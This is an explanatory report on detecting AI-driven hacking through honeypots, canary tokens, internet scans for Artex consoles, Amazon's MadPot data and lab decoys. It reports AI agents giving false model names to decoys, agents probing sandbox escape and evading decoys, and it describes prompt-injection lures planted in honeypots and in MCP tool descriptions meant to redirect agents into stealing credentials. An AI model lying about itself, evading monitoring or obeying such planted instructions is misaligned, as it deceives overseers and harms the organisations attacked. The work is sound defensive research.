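# Honeypots and Threat Intelligence as Early Warning of AI Hacking

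## What field monitoring of AI hacking tries to measure

Field monitoring of AI hacking means gathering evidence about attackers who use artificial intelligence, both from computers in ordinary use and from decoys placed among them. Most of the concern is about AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. As of late 2026, agents can find a weakness in an organisation's systems, get in through it and copy data out, sometimes given little more than the target's name. Such attacks leave traces in the records of security firms, AI companies and governments.

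The practical question is who would notice, and how soon, if AI agents were breaking into systems in growing numbers. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since the summer, but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and dated its start to September. That places the start of the rise at about the time of Martin's press report. The dates alone do not show whether the agency took two months to recognise the pattern or two months to publish it.

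Both statements could also be true, because Martin wrote about attacks of every kind and the NCSC wrote about attacks involving AI. If criminals who used to work by hand had switched to agents, the number of attacks involving AI would rise while the total stayed the same.

### Agents, frameworks and attacks on AI

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a control loop. Harnesses also manage the model's memory and determine when a human operator has to step in (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An offensive framework is a packaged harness for attacking systems. Developers usually write these frameworks for penetration testing, in which an organisation asks specialists to break into its own network and report the weaknesses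 they find.

Most of the warnings of autumn 2026 concern Artex, a framework that a Chinese security engineer released on the code-sharing site GitHub that summer. The user types a goal in ordinary words, and agents turn it into commands and run them. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that Artex works with any model, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. The engineer took Artex down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The NCSC has named five other frameworks, so a monitor that looked only for Artex would miss part of the activity.

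Scripts have scanned the internet for weak passwords for decades, and a monitor has to tell them from AI agents. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI in security work, borrows a distinction from robotics between automation, which executes predefined steps, and autonomy, which adapts to situations that nobody programmed. A bot that tries the same thousand passwords on every server is automated, whereas an agent reads the error message, works out which login system produced it and tries something else. Some writers use "agent" more narrowly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, includes a scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, which would exclude most of today's agents.

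In an AI-assisted attack, people do the work and use AI for help, such as writing code or a convincing email. In an AI-run attack, an AI agent carries out intrusion steps itself, with some or no human direction. The difference is one of degree. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) defines six levels of autonomy, from 0 (no tools) to 5 (full autonomy). Systems at level 2 help with planning while humans execute, and AI-run attacks start above that level.

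Johnson describes a case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which an AI-run attack needed little direction. The attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to try or how to look. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to the organisation's database. Because a person picked the victim, the attack was AI-run but not fully autonomous.

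Public statements do not follow these definitions. The NCSC's November post refers to "AI-assisted" attacks, but it concerns attackers who use agentic frameworks, and much of that activity is AI-run by the definition above. Anyone who combines counts from several publishers has to classify the attacks by what the AI did rather than by the publisher's label.

Attacks on AI software, in which the AI system is the victim or the way in, are a separate matter. A common method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, to make the model follow instructions its operator did not give. An NCSC assessment of the threat up to 2027 distinguishes AI tools that let more people break into systems from AI systems that give attackers more targets. News and official notices often combine the two problems. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks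 Against US Government* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI, describes agents that break into networks, then warns companies that hidden prompts in emails and invoices could trick their own AI tools.

Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, reports that AI-related infrastructure exposed on the internet grew 63% in nine months. This figure measures growth in possible targets, not in AI attackers, although a single campaign can involve both. Amazon's investigators, whose findings Greig summarises, found groups that used Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then used those keys to run more agents to hunt for more keys.

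### Capability, prevalence, autonomy and harm

Claims about AI hacking mix up four quantities. Capability is what a model can do in a test. Prevalence is how often attackers use that capability. Autonomy is how much of an attack the AI runs, and harm is the damage the attack causes.

They can vary independently. Suppose an attacker uses an AI agent to break into a freight company's file server. The agent looks for a way in, the attacker approves each step, and 4,000 customer records are stolen.

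- **Capability** rises if an AI company releases a model that can cross a practice network where every earlier model got stuck. The freight company's attacker keeps using last year's cheap model, and nothing about the break-in changes.
- **Prevalence** rises if thirty other criminals, who used to rob freight companies by hand, buy the same tool and go on taking the same files from the same companies. More of the intrusions now involve AI, with no better model, no less supervision and no extra loss.
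- **Autonomy** rises if the attacker tires of approving steps and goes to bed. The agent finishes by morning, with the same 4,000 records.
- **Harm** rises if the company happened to keep the passwords to its customers' warehouses in the same folder. An identical intrusion now opens forty more businesses.

These quantities influence one another. For example, a more capable model is easier for an attacker to leave running unsupervised. But a measurement of one is weak evidence about the others, and most published figures for 2026 measure only one.

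The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models at breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. Capability therefore depends on both the model and its harness, so a ranking of models alone can go out of date even if nobody releases a new one. The term is also ambiguous. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's November post as finding that the frameworks provide "no new capability" to the typical attacker but also contribute to "an uplift in capability". The first phrase most likely refers to which attacks are possible, and the second to how many of them one person can carry out in a day.

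The highest reported level of autonomy in AI attacks rose quickly in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, cited an AI developer's finding that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, and noted that nobody had yet reported a real-world end-to-end AI attack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes one that Google had reported by 16 November. A first case doesn't show how common such attacks are. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, gives some idea of how attacks are distributed across levels of autonomy. Of 289 published attacks since 2023, it classes 25 as run by the AI on its own, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as help to a human.

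Harm has the most concrete numbers, but they are easy to overread. According to the FBI's 13 November alert on Artex, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), Artex campaigns stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The alert also reports attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations downstream of a compromised backup service, but these may not have succeeded. When attackers using Artex reportedly hit the European Commission in October, staff lost payroll, leave requests and other personnel services for more than ten days. Some of that disruption may have come from the Commission's own response, since it took several services offline as a precaution, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

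The figures for prevalence are the poorest. According to the accounts by Johnson and Martin, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" without giving a number of incidents or a rate. The FBI's December notice gives no count either.

### Why laboratory tests are not enough

Capability tests are cheaper to run than any of this monitoring, can be repeated, and keep improving. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two models had solved the hardest practice network built by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the institute had planted no flaw in that network for the models to find. A test like this shows what is possible under set conditions, and can do so before any criminal has tried it.

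Laboratory testing leaves out the attacker's choice of model. The FBI examined Artex installations under attackers' control and found that the most common models were Chinese, above all the DeepSeek Flash family. It attributed this to their balance of ability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards once the user presents the job as penetration testing. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui likewise said that the models in the cases he follows are older ones. Laboratories tend to focus on the newest and strongest models, so someone relying only on their results would have missed the ones attackers were using. Field data show what attackers do with the tools they can afford, against organisations that may or may not have fixed their known weaknesses. Only field data can show that attackers are leaving an existing capability unused.

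### The five instruments

Almost all field evidence begins as telemetry, the records a system keeps of incoming traffic and activity, such as connections, commands and timings. The FBI's December notice lists traits that telemetry can reveal in agents: fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that have just failed, and use of newly found passwords. Security firms, AI companies and governments turn such records into threat intelligence that they share, such as a list of internet addresses that attackers have used. This intelligence goes out of date, and the FBI cautions that an address on the FBI's own list may later pass to a harmless service.

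A honeypot is a decoy computer or service with no legitimate users, set up so that its owner can record whoever interacts with it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) distinguishes passive honeypots, which wait in an unused part of a network, from active ones, which initiate contact as a victim would, for example by visiting a suspicious web page. Honeypots are useful for measurement because ordinary users have no reason to contact them. Some researchers have built honeypots specifically to tell AI agents from other visitors.

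Honeypots and four other instruments supply nearly everything that the public knows about AI hacking in the field:

| Instrument | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Every visit to the decoy, command by command | Attackers who choose a particular victim and never meet the decoy |
| Internet scans | Machines that answer on the open internet, including control consoles of offensive frameworks | Anything behind a firewall, and what the owner of a console does with it |
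| AI companies' logs | Requests to the company's own models, including attacks that failed | Open-weight models on other people's machines, and rivals' models |
| Investigations of intrusions | The course of one break-in, as far as traces survive | Break-ins that nobody noticed or paid anyone to examine |
| Counts of published incidents | Changes over years and across many victims | Attacks that nobody wrote up |

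Scans count machines, honeypots count visits or sessions, AI companies count accounts or requests, and databases count stories. Their totals therefore cannot be added, and a rise in one may not appear in the others.

### What an early warning has to be

A signal from any of these instruments can serve as an early warning only if someone can tell that AI was involved. Disruption alone, however large, does not show its cause. Microsoft 365 failed the day before the FBI issued its alert on Friday 13 November, US aviation authorities grounded flights nationwide for hours that Friday, and major US banks had trouble the following Monday. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found that officials had linked none of these outages to Artex. Some agents do leave identifiable traces. The FBI has seen the word "artex" in the label a program uses to identify itself to a website, but warns that attackers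 may alter such labels. The NCSC considers today's frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but thinks this may change if later ones prioritise stealth. Recorded prevalence could then fall while the real number of attacks rose.

The signal must also be representative, or at least its distortions must be known. This depends on coverage, the share of all relevant activity that an instrument can detect. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed Artex consoles in early November. The FBI cited a slightly later count of over 1,600 and thought total deployments were probably much higher, because a scan cannot reach private networks. Careful attackers are presumably more likely to hide their consoles, so the ones a scan finds may belong disproportionately to careless attackers, and to researchers and testers with nothing to hide. Coverage is different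 from the base rate, the actual share of all recorded attacks that AI agents carry out, which determines how far anyone can trust a handful of detections.

Finally, the signal has to be timely. Lead time is the time between a warning signal and the harm or decision it was needed for. A single victim may have very little, since the FBI reports Artex intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Public disclosure can take weeks. The FBI's November alert dated malicious use of Artex to August at the latest, a gap of at least ten weeks. The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack against it on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November, after the news outlet Politico had reported it.

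A ten-week delay was too long for the organisations attacked in September, but a company that had not yet fixed its known weaknesses could still use the alert. An AI company deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold (a level of danger at which it has said it will act) may have to decide before release, and the decision is hard to reverse for an open-weight model. Faster warnings are also less certain. A honeypot can flag a suspicious session within seconds, but with little evidence and from only one part of the internet, while a full investigation can take weeks to establish what the AI did.

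## Honeypots and internet scans

In October 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, reported on a honeypot built to catch AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) revised that account in January 2025, after the honeypot had run for about three months. The honeypot tests visitors while they are connected. Most later honeypots only record what visitors do, so researchers have to work out afterwards whether an AI was behind it.

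### Palisade's decoy for AI agents

The decoy imitates a server that accepts SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it. Bots try common passwords on such servers all day. Reworr and Volkov started from Cowrie, free honeypot software that lets an intruder log in and gives believable replies to commands, and configured it to look like a real, vulnerable machine. They then planted text meant for language models in the banner that appears on connection, the output of common commands, and files on the server.

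Here the defender uses prompt injection. One banner is written as an important message to the language model, with a request to return the command "cat8193" before continuing its task. The output of a command that shows the system's version mentions a secret command whose key is the name of the first US president. A visitor who types the command with "Washington" reaches a second level, with a prompt to write a poem about the visitor's original purpose and goals on the server. If an agent answers truthfully, its poem would reveal what the attacker had told it to do.

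The researchers settled on these two steps after trials on an SSH hacking agent they had built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. A blunt order to ignore all previous instructions worked less often than a message presented as important. The planted text also worked less often when it asked the agent to reveal its instructions. The decoy therefore asks for something harmless first, and tries to extract the instructions only if the visitor complies.

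The test also measures how quickly the attacker replies. In the trials, the GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas human testers needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Reworr and Volkov set their cut-off at 1.7 seconds, but most of the bots already attacking the decoy replied faster than that too. A fast reply therefore rules out a person at a keyboard but not a simple password-guessing script, which is just as fast as an agent. Only the planted question separates agents from scripts, because an ordinary script cannot work out who the first president was.

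| Visitor | Follows the planted instruction? | Replies within 1.7 seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| AI agent | Often | Usually, if it resembles the GPT-4o agents in the trials |
| Person | Only by choice | No |

Palisade labels a visitor a "potential" AI agent if it follows the instruction, and a "confirmed" one if it also replies fast enough. "Confirmed" is a little strong, because the study prints the planted texts and anyone who has read it could write a script that returns the right command in milliseconds.

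To attract visitors, the researchers spread the decoy over 10 internet addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that suggested a government defence project, and had it listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines for internet-connected machines. The decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions. Eight of them, about one in a million, led to a possible AI agent.

Reworr and Volkov describe two of these sessions. In one, the visitor obeyed the planted message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its instructions. It passed both tests, although its median was right at a cut-off based on a single model. In the other, the visitor also obeyed, but often took more than ten seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was more likely a person who had gone along with the instruction, but could not rule out a slow agent. So at least one of the eight possible agents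 was probably human, and with more than eight million interactions, even a tiny false-alarm rate could account for the others.

The 1.7-second cut-off is also dated, because many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they act. An agent built on one may respond more slowly than the cut-off and so look human. An agent whose operator approves each step would also look human.

In February 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 10,832,565 interactions. It still showed eight potential agents, one of them confirmed. Six of the eight detections came from two addresses that differ only in their last digit, which suggests a single operator. By December 2025, Palisade Research had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

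The increase is smaller than it looks. The six new detections came from only three addresses, and one address in Thailand accounted for four of them. One of the two newly confirmed agents, at an address in Singapore, was already listed in February as a potential agent. Its total was one attempt then and is still one, so Palisade apparently reclassified an old session. That leaves one newly confirmed agent, in Poland, in about ten months and 5.8 million interactions.

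The rate stayed close to one potential agent per million interactions throughout, but a single attacker can account for many interactions. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts, nearly 1% of the total. A crude bot can add a hundred thousand interactions to the count while an agent that visits once adds only one, so AI agents may make up a much larger share of attackers than of interactions. The figures also end in December 2025, before Artex existed, so they don't cover the rise that the NCSC reported in the autumn of 2026.

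### Decoys that imitate web services and AI software

A decoy SSH server mostly attracts bots that guess passwords. More recent decoys imitate web applications and, increasingly, the software that companies use to run AI. The security firm Sekoia set up a fake Flowise server, imitating a tool for building applications on top of language models. One intruder stole the server's credentials and tried to misuse the AI agent on it. This was an attack on AI by the definitions used here. The intruder could have been a person, a script or an AI agent.

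A case from late August 2026 shows how easily a script can be mistaken for something more sophisticated. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr (2026), describes a small group of decoy machines that offered files containing what looked like cloud passwords. Each password was a canary token, a fake credential that raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took seventeen sets of these credentials. Within ten seconds, they appeared in requests for the cheapest model on Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out AI models.

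The same thing happened from other addresses over the following days, bringing the total to six addresses and 53 stolen credentials. Every run followed the same pattern, and hrbrmstr concluded that one operator was running one script. The script also falsely labeled its requests, some as coming from the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A monitor that searched its records for AI-related labels, or for attackers who use a password seconds after stealing it, would have flagged this script as an AI agent, and one that counted each address as an attacker would have reported six.

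Other decoys use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools, with each one's description and required inputs, and the agent can then call them. If a company leaves such a server open to the internet, outsiders can call the tools too.

One MCP decoy ran without a password from May to July 2026. According to a summary on OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a threat intelligence site, about 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Nineteen were looking for credentials, and four tried to break out of the closed environment the server ran in. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense.

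None of these figures shows that the attackers were AI. MCP was designed for AI agents, but its messages are structured text that any script can send, so using the protocol is weak evidence of an AI agent. OffSeq calls the 24 sources "operators" and describes no test, such as a planted question, that would distinguish an agent from a person with a script. The summary also reports that tool calls grew from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with only 24 sources, one or two busy visitors could have produced that rise.

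### Amazon's 94-action session

The most detailed record of a suspected AI agent in a decoy comes from MadPot, a honeypot network run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). MadPot has tens of thousands of sensors and logs nearly 2 billion interactions a day. Amazon published its findings from the past year on 3 December 2026, and *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) describes them in full.

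Amazon set up one sensor as an MCP server with fake tools for fetching cloud credentials and running commands. A visitor asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked the one that returned credentials and used it correctly. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH. In 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It scheduled jobs to keep its access, listed the account's storage, users and web distribution settings, and asked for a key to Amazon Bedrock. It also tried five ways of copying fake data out, switching to another when one failed.

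Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent, based on how quickly it understood unfamiliar tools and on the timing of its actions. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, reports that about a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than half a second, and that the longest gaps, of 30 to 68 seconds, coincided with changes of tactics.

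The speed practically rules out a person at a keyboard, since nobody reads a list of tools and types a correct request in a third of a second. It is harder to tell an agent from a script, because most of the evidence fits both. A tested script makes no syntax errors either, and it can test stolen credentials within ten seconds, as hrbrmstr's case shows. The commands that list storage and users are the same in every Amazon account, so an attacker can prepare them in advance. A script can also include five methods of copying data and try each in turn.

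According to Antipov, Amazon accepts that an ordinary script could have matched the speed, but not that it could have called unfamiliar tools. This is Amazon's best argument, and it is persuasive but not conclusive. An MCP server describes its tools in a fixed format, including the inputs each requires, so a script could search the list for words such as "credential" or "command" and fill in the inputs from the description. How hard that would have been depends on how Amazon named and described the tools.

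The 348 milliseconds also cast some doubt on Amazon's conclusion, because that is fast for a language model. In 2024, Palisade's GPT-4o agents typically took up to 1.7 seconds, nearly five times as long, though some models are now much quicker. Suppose the request was 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model writes one by one), and that the network and the reading of the descriptions took 150 milliseconds. The model would then have had to write about 150 tokens per second. Small models on fast hardware can do that, but a large model that reasons at length before each action cannot reply within 348 milliseconds.

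The rest of the session was much slower. The 94 actions took 12.7 minutes, an average of about eight seconds each. That is well above Palisade's cut-off, although a few long pauses raised the average. Bursts of very fast actions between long pauses would fit an agent that writes a short program, runs it, studies the results and plans the next stage. They would also fit a script that had to wait for slow commands, or a person who occasionally started another script.

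Amazon's moderate confidence therefore seems about right. An agent working partly through prepared code is the most likely explanation, but an elaborate script remains possible. An agent would be more likely if the visitor's second attempt at copying data corrected the specific fault reported in the first error message, because a script with a fixed list of methods would have moved to the next one regardless of the error. A planted question like Palisade's would have provided stronger evidence.

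Even if this visitor was an AI agent, one session doesn't show how common such agents are. Estimating that would require Amazon to publish how many MadPot sessions it examined in this way and how many looked like agents.

A different MadPot sensor produced stronger evidence that attackers use AI. It imitated a server that runs a language model and is open for anyone to use. An attacker ran a team of agents through it and gave them tasks such as guessing passwords on file servers, probing websites and thinking up cryptocurrency frauds. The attacker also created a chat channel where the agents could share scan results and ask each other what to do next. The tasks passed through the decoy, so Amazon did not have to infer the use of AI from the speed or style of the commands. However, this kind of decoy won't detect attackers who pay for a model or run their own, because they have no reason to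 use it.

### The rise in attacks on AI software

The most widely repeated figure from Amazon's findings was an 800% increase in attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems. MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, gives the first-quarter count as 689,000, which makes the increase almost exactly 800%.

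These are attacks on AI software, such as model servers, the gateways in front of them and MCP servers, not attacks by AI. The count includes attempts by old scanning programs updated to look for flaws in AI software, but excludes break-ins by AI agents at ordinary web shops. Attempts against all the other technologies that MadPot tracks grew by about 80% over the same two quarters. If AI agents were making attackers more productive in general, they should account for some of that growth, but Amazon has not said how much, if any, comes from agents.

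AI agents can also be the targets of attacks. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) dates one such MadPot case to August. An intruder on a decoy MCP server tried to add fake tools whose descriptions contained hidden instructions for any agent that read them, including instructions to send credentials to an outside server and write ransomware. This reversed Palisade's method, since the attacker planted the instructions in a defender's decoy. Amazon did not see any agent read the text, and thought the intruder was testing the technique.

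Amazon also reported that attacks arrive sooner. In 2024, new sensors that imitated AI software received their first exploit aimed at such software after a median of 19.5 hours. By 2026 the median was 107 minutes, and the quickest visit came 87 seconds after a sensor went online. There are simpler explanations for this change than AI-driven attackers working at machine speed.

The most important one is volume. The first exploit reaches a new sensor sooner if more attackers are searching, even if none of them is any faster. Suppose exploits reach a sensor at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The median wait for the first is then ln 2 / *r*, or about 0.69 / *r* hours. A median of 19.5 hours corresponds to one exploit every 28 hours, and a median of 107 minutes to one every two and a half hours. An elevenfold rise in traffic would therefore produce the whole fall. MadPot's count of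 exploit attempts on AI systems rose ninefold between the first and third quarters of 2026 alone, so the shorter median wait and the higher count may well reflect the same trend.

Ordinary scripts were also faster than this years ago. In 2023 AWS wrote that attackers found a new MadPot sensor within about 90 seconds. A later AWS post, *Real-time malware defense*, also gives 90 seconds for discovery, and adds that the first exploitation attempts come within three minutes. By comparison, 107 minutes is slow and the record of 87 seconds is unremarkable. Attackers seem to be treating AI software more and more the way they have long treated everything else on the internet.

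*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63%, while exposed industrial control systems grew by only 4%. That growth cannot by itself account for a ninefold rise in attacks, but it makes searching for exposed AI machines more worthwhile, as do the cloud credentials and free computing power they offer attackers. New flaws also contribute, with nearly half of the exploits that MadPot recorded against AI software in 2026 using vulnerabilities that became public that year.

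MadPot has also changed. An earlier AWS post described adding hundreds of new detections and imitated services to the network. A honeypot can recognise an attack on a particular program only if it imitates that program or knows what the attack looks like, so better sensors raise the number of recognised attacks even when attackers do nothing new. This might also partly explain why more than 70% of the exploits against AI software in 2026 had never appeared in MadPot's data before. Techzine once put the network's daily volume at more than 100 million connection attempts, while the current figure is nearly 2 billion interactions. Both descriptions mention tens of thousands of sensors, so the gap probably reflects a change in what Amazon counts as well as growth in traffic.

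Attacks on AI software very likely increased sharply in 2026. Attempts against AI systems grew by 800%, compared with 80% for everything else. That gap is too large to dismiss as an artefact without evidence that Amazon added AI sensors on a similar scale during the year. However, the increase is better evidence of what attackers want to target than of which tools they use, for which it is only weak evidence.

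### Scans for attackers' own servers

Internet scans, by contrast, look for attackers' machines. They are often the only way to find the Artex program itself, because it runs on the attacker's server and no copy reaches the victim's computer.

A scanning company connects to every public internet address, requests a web page and stores the reply. Operators control Artex's agents from a web console, and every version includes the same browser-tab icon. Anyone with the stored replies can search them for that icon. This also finds translated and renamed copies, provided their developers kept the icon. About three-quarters of the consoles also used the default port, 8787, the numbered channel on which the server listens.

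The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports the largest such count. Researchers searched scans from 1 June to 24 November 2026 and found 8,427 exposed consoles. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after 8 October, the day the developer removed the code from GitHub. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

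The article contrasts this with the purpose of the removal, which was to slow Artex down. The removal clearly failed, but the figures do not show that it made matters worse. By those figures, 831 consoles appeared before 8 October. Fewer than 10 a week were appearing in August, so most of the 831 presumably appeared in September and the first days of October, which means the number was already climbing steeply. An English translation came out on the day of the removal and kept the code available. Publicity probably helped Artex spread too. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, people were making a new copy of the translation on GitHub about every two minutes. Some of them will have been criminals, and others defenders who had just read the alert.

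The total of 8,427 covers nearly six months. The median console stayed reachable for eight days, although 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. About 4,200 were online in the last week, and this is the count to compare with the 1,465 that Censys found in early November. The difference may reflect growth over three weeks or the reach of the icon method, so the two counts don't establish a trend.

The number of addresses can also overstate the number of attackers. The researchers count a console twice if it moves to a new server, which may happen often given the median life of eight days. One attacker can run several consoles. The Hacker News says that many consoles belong to researchers and penetration testers. Decoys that imitate Artex, if anyone has built them, would also carry the icon.

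The count can also be too low. Several people can share one console, and the scan misses consoles that are hidden on private networks or whose operators have replaced the icon. It would also miss the commercial version if that has a different icon. The interface language doesn't show where operators are, because they may have installed a version that isn't in their own language. Among consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean.

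Most importantly, an exposed console does not show that anyone has used it to attack. The files on an attacker's server can sometimes show this, if the owner has left them exposed too. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes such a server, found in April. An internet scan would have recorded only a single address, but the files showed that the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and another agent called OpenClaw to support a campaign that scanned millions of targets and exploited more than 900. The attacker then went through the results and concentrated on the more valuable victims.

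The console count is best read as a measure of how many people have installed Artex and left it visible. It is quick, cheap and repeatable. Moved servers and curious researchers can't easily explain a hundredfold rise in new consoles per week, so the count shows that the tool spread in the autumn of 2026. Other evidence is needed to show whether intrusions made with Artex rose by a similar factor.

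### What decoys and scans miss

Honeypot data overrepresent broad, low-effort attacks, because honeypots mostly catch attackers who scan the internet and attack whatever responds. An agent sent after one chosen victim, as in CrowdStrike's Argentine case, has no reason to visit a decoy that belongs to someone else. Reworr and Volkov list this among the limits of their study, and add that attackers who pursue better-defended systems may use more sophisticated methods than their decoy recorded. They used suggestive domain names to try to attract such attackers, but a group that selects its victims carefully would probably check who owns the address.

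Public decoys also don't record what attackers do inside an organisation. Honeypots in a company's own network can, and they can work well against agents. Schoenhentz (2026), in *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, describes a test by Trapster, a company that sells such decoys. An AI agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable copy of a corporate network, touched the decoy in its first scan, and lost access when a firewall automatically blocked its address. The decoy detected the agent only because it scanned the network. An agent that arrived with a stolen password and went straight to the right server would have avoided detection by the decoy. Alerts from internal decoys also usually stay with the company that owns them, so they add nothing to a public estimate of prevalence.

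Canary tokens somewhat extend a decoy's reach because they raise an alert wherever the thief uses them. On 3 September, the operator in hrbrmstr's case tried a stolen canary credential from a machine that had never touched any of the decoys and would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Attackers who recognise a decoy and leave are the hardest to count. AWS writes that attackers know such networks exist and often change their techniques, and that it keeps altering MadPot in response. AI agents make the problem worse for a test like Palisade's, which works only if the agent follows instructions it finds on a stranger's server. To protect ordinary users, AI companies train their models to ignore such instructions. As they succeed, the honeypot's sensitivity (the share of real AI agents it flags) falls. Palisade's steady rate of one potential agent per million interactions in 2025 could mean that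 agents stayed rare, or that more came and a smaller share followed the instructions.

An attacker can also tell the agent to watch for decoys. If it finds one, it might connect, run two or three commands and disconnect, and its session would look like thousands of others left by ordinary bots. Amazon's suspected agent instead spent nearly 13 minutes in the decoy and tried five times to steal data that Amazon had made up. Field data alone cannot show how often agents spot a decoy and leave, because nobody identifies the ones that do. Controlled trials can help. Tracebit, which supplied hrbrmstr's canary tokens, has built an automated test network in Amazon's cloud where it sets decoys in front of leading AI agents and scores whether each technique stops an agent or only slows it down.

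## Laboratory tests of recognising an AI attacker

Amazon could only estimate whether its 94-action visitor was an AI agent. In a laboratory, researchers launch the attackers themselves, so they know what was behind every session. They can measure how often a detector catches AI agents (its sensitivity) and, if they also send in people and scripts, how often it mistakes those for AI agents (its false-positive rate). They can also repeat an attack with one thing changed, such as the model or its instructions. Laboratory tests can't show how well the detector would work against real attackers, who choose their own models and tools and may ignore the decoy altogether.

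*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed work of this kind. Reworr also co-wrote the earlier study of Palisade's honeypot, which tried to establish whether a visitor was an AI agent. *Say Shibboleth* assumes the visitor is one and tries to identify its model and harness, using only the requests and commands that reach the defender's server.

### Decoys that ask for a name

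The title refers to a biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced "shibboleth". Most of what an attacker does on a server is less revealing. The researchers call each point of contact a gate and define how well it separates attackers:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(A′))]

Here A and A′ are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(A) is the distribution of what A enters at gate g. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of answers under the two distributions, and E averages over all pairs. Suppose one agent logs in as "root" 80% of the time and another does so 60% of the time, and both otherwise use "admin". The distance is 0.2, so a single login is weak evidence of which agent it was. The distance is 1 if two agents never give the same answer.

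Nobody can calculate δ for a real service, so the researchers estimated it by trial. One AI agent designed a decoy, others attacked it, and another judged how well it could tell the recordings apart. The attacking agents were also asked afterwards whether they had suspected a trap, and the design agents used the answers in the next revision.

One of the resulting decoys is an MCP server that offers passwords and keys for a set of electrical substations. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server ask the visitor's model to write text. The decoy makes this feature compulsory and requires the visitor to name the model that will do this, so the question looks like a technical formality. It rejects malformed names and never shows an example of a valid one, because agents would copy it. It also requires a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change before it hands over the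 keys.

A second decoy imitates an office that approves technical changes, using A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate. A third is an SSH server that requests the names of the model and the harness. The researchers attacked these decoys with 15 models, mostly in three popular harnesses, and gave each agent one of seven tasks, such as collecting passwords or getting in unnoticed.

The agents often gave false names. Across the three decoys, 95% of runs included at least one name and 32% included at least one false name. In 25% of runs, the agent gave both its true name and a false one. The most widely used false name was that of a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since retired, which 13 of the 15 models gave at some point. In one run, an agent built on xAI's Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different strings and gave its true name once.

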